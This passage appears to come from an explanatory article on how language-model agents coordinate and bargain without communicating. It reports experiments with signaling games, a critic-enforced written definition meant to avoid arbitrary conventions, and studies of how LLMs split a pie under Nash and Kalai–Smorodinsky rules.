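In the miniature Hanabi game, nearly all the models matched A with 1 and C with 2, because A comes before C and 1 comes before 2. A method that ignores labels could score at most 8.

The same habit failed in the cat-and-dog game because the models ordered the bulb's states in two ways. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so a dark bulb meant a cat. Alphabetical order is also fragile because it can change with the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

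Labels can also lead a model to choose a lower payoff. In another game, one lever paid 1.01 and a different one carried a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever.

Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy did not help either. Playing Alice as a text agent, the model showed Bob the animal about 75% of the time when the prompt didn't mention the copy. When the prompt did, it showed the animal about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Newer models vary as widely. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 showed the animal in 74% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 11%.

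### A written definition and a critic

The researchers first wrote a definition by hand: an agent should avoid any move that depends on a signaling code or division of roles that an equivalent one could replace. This roughly puts the principle behind other-play into words. The models get no list of symmetries, so each has to judge whether a convention is arbitrary.

Text agents applied the definition well in the cat-and-dog game. Four models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2) scored exactly 5 in all 16 pairings, although each pairing played only five games. Without the definition, scores ranged from −1 to 7. Worked examples of good play in other games helped far less reliably.

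The definition also lowered scores where a convention would have been useful. With it, code agents fell below the safe score in the miniature Hanabi game. In the ten-round game without the definition, text agents paired with copies of themselves developed a code during play and earned about 96 (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83 (GPT-5.2). With the definition, both took the safe score of 50.

To find a better definition, the researchers set up an automatic search in which a critic enforces the text:

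1. Grok 4.1 Fast writes programs in independent runs, without seeing the definition.
2. A language model acting as critic reads a program, the rules and the definition. It judges each player's half separately, since that half will meet a stranger's, and rewrites the program if either half fails.
3. The critic repeats this up to four times.
4. The researchers' code pairs the finished programs from different runs and averages their scores.
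5. GPT-5.4 proposes changes to the definition, and the search keeps the versions that do best across two training games, one of them cat and dog.

The runs exchange no messages, so the definition is the only thing a designer can change to make them compatible. The search settled on a single sentence, which favors actions that would be reasonable under any of several plausible ways the partner might interpret the situation. It also helped Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent and brought modest gains when programs by different models were paired. It did not help the other models coordinate across their own runs.

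The experiments compare the same models with and without a definition, and include no other-play agents trained on these games. The closest comparison with trained agents is in a small version of Hanabi, where the text agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that high-entropy training reaches.

The design fits the revised problem in which principals may share high-level ideas but no code, seeds or parameters. Each firm can keep its own model and program, and neither definition mentions a particular game. But written text can also carry arbitrary agreements that the revision was meant to exclude. A definition that included "a lit bulb means a cat" would earn 10 points, but it would be as arbitrary as the shared random network in the two-stage lever game. The models' common habits can also carry arbitrary conventions, which no principal agreed to.

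### Copies of one model with separate rewards

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on one-shot games with no communication, where each player had its own reward. Two copies of a model each saw the payoff table and were told that the other player was the same model and that they should maximize their own reward. Each copy then returned a probability for every action.

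A score of 0 meant the pair did as well as in the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, the benchmark for independent play. A score of 1 meant the highest possible total and −1 the lowest. The seven scored two-player games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, a matching game, a game that rewards different choices, and Bach or Stravinsky, usually called battle of the sexes.

The two commercially hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in almost every game. Gemini reached the best total in five of the seven games. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to it in four but scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and battle of the sexes. Most of the 11 smaller open-weight models gained something in games that reward matching choices, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose differently. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88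 in battle of the sexes, as if both copies had chosen their own favorites.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the effect to shared identity. A model that knows its partner reasons as it does can predict the partner's choice by examining its own. This helps when the two should make the same choice but hurts when their choices should differ.

That explanation is enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not fully explain battle of the sexes. With the paper's example payoffs of 3 and 2, two copies that both choose option A earn 5 in total. Players who treat the two concerts and the two roles alike can expect a total of at most 2.5, a score of about 0.04. With only two concerts, they could reach 0.47 only if each player's favorite paid more than 30 times as much as the other concert. GPT-5.6 Luna must therefore have been using something that differed between the options or the players, such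 as the name "A".

The researchers rotated the action labels between trials to cancel any preference for the first option. But if both copies in a trial received the same rotated table, a shared tendency to pick the first option would still produce a match.

All of these tests used self-play. If a steelmaker and a carmaker used different models, their agents would not share the same habits, and the cat-and-dog results suggest that this difference matters.

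### How language models divide a pie

The most direct evidence on demand games comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models on 38 games, including a repeated demand game. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the pie, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When different models played each other, their average demands fell between 32% and 51%.

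Models have different habits, but most are cautious. Two agents that each ask for 41% leave 18% of the pie unclaimed, and two that each ask for 32% leave 36%, while two that each ask for 51% reach no deal. These figures are only a rough guide because they use averages, which don't show changes from round to round. They also don't show which fairness rule a model prefers, because the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all recommend half when both players value the pie alike.

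Affonso also found that a model's willingness to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not predict its demands, so a firm can't infer how an agent will bargain from how cooperative it is elsewhere. The study has the least evidence on its strongest models, which played only against fixed strategies, once per combination.

Similar models seem to bargain more successfully with each other. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, paired 23 open-weight models in every combination, including with themselves, for five rounds of dividing a dollar. After each round, the players saw each other's demand and reasoning. The researchers separately measured how similarly two models represent the same texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from 0 to 1 was associated with 14% to 30% higher earnings, depending on the texts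 used.

Potter and colleagues found that the link between models' similarity and their success remained after they controlled for the gap between the two demands, so similar demands do not fully explain it. Similar demands are no advantage in themselves, since two demands of 60 fail. Across their games, the link was strongest for the early layers of the networks, and they suggest that a shared grasp of basic word meanings is responsible. This is a correlation, and similarities the researchers did not measure may explain it.

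A firm's instructions can also move the split. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes 9,840 supply-chain negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents made offers over several rounds and had private information, so this was not a demand game. They agreed 98.9% of the time. A model's provider was a more reliable predictor of which side gained than its capability was. How patient the prompt told the agent to be had the strongest influence, accounting for 90% of the explained variance in the division. Limiting the agents to numerical offers also shifted the gains, in directions that depended on the provider.

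*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that in economic theory, too, patience gives bargaining power when two bargainers alternate offers, and that the split approaches the Nash solution as both become very patient. But a firm can write any degree of patience into a prompt, regardless of how much delay actually harms it, and there is no reason to expect two firms that do this separately to reach the same split.

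*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that fairness in language-model bargaining emerges from pretraining but is not guaranteed, and that aggressive reward-maximizing prompts are associated with violations of fairness. Models that share a habit of splitting evenly may therefore lose it once each firm instructs its agent to win.

### Naming the rule

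In the unequal pie, the Nash split gives each player 45, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky split gives player 1 60 and player 2 30. Neither of the two written definitions would determine which split to use. Under the definition that the search found, player 1 should presumably ask for 45 and player 2 for 30, since these demands are safe against either rule. This caution resembles paying to show Bob the animal, except that here player 1's firm could exploit it by asking for 60.

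The handwritten definition is less clear about whether the two splits are equivalent. An agent that compares total payoffs would treat them as equivalent and avoid both, but one that compares each player's payoff would not, and could keep either.

Suppose instead that both firms add one sentence to their agents' instructions: "Ask for your share under the Nash solution." Both models know the name and can calculate the product of gains, so they ask for 45 each. If the sentence names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, they ask for 60 and 30. Both sentences prevent a mismatch equally well, and the game's symmetries support neither. The sentence settles the split because both firms adopted it, and the firm that would do better under the other rule may refuse to adopt it.

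A vaguer sentence would not be enough, because bargaining solutions can divide the same pie differently. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example with one risk-neutral and one risk-averse bargainer. If the risk-neutral bargainer gets a share *x* of the pie, the payoffs are *x* and √(1 − *x*). The Nash solution maximizes *x*√(1 − *x*), which gives the risk-neutral bargainer two thirds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets *x* = √(1 − *x*), which gives about 0.618, and an equal split gives one half.

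"Divide the pie fairly" could mean any of these. If the risk-neutral agent uses the Nash rule and the other uses Kalai–Smorodinsky, they ask for about 0.667 and 0.382 of the pie. These shares add up to slightly more than the whole, so both agents get nothing. Even if they use the same rule, they need the same payoff figures to calculate the same split. If only the second agent knows how risk-averse it is, the first will calculate a different split.

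The agents must also follow the sentence. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, one of the earlier studies, concludes that training signals alone cannot make negotiating agents comply reliably with norms, and it argues for a mechanism that enforces them during the negotiation. When the rule is named and the payoffs are known, a short program can do this by calculating the correct demand and blocking any other. The critic in the cat-and-dog experiment had the harder job of judging whether a convention was arbitrary. None of the experiments described here has paired models from different firms on an unequal pie under a named rule.
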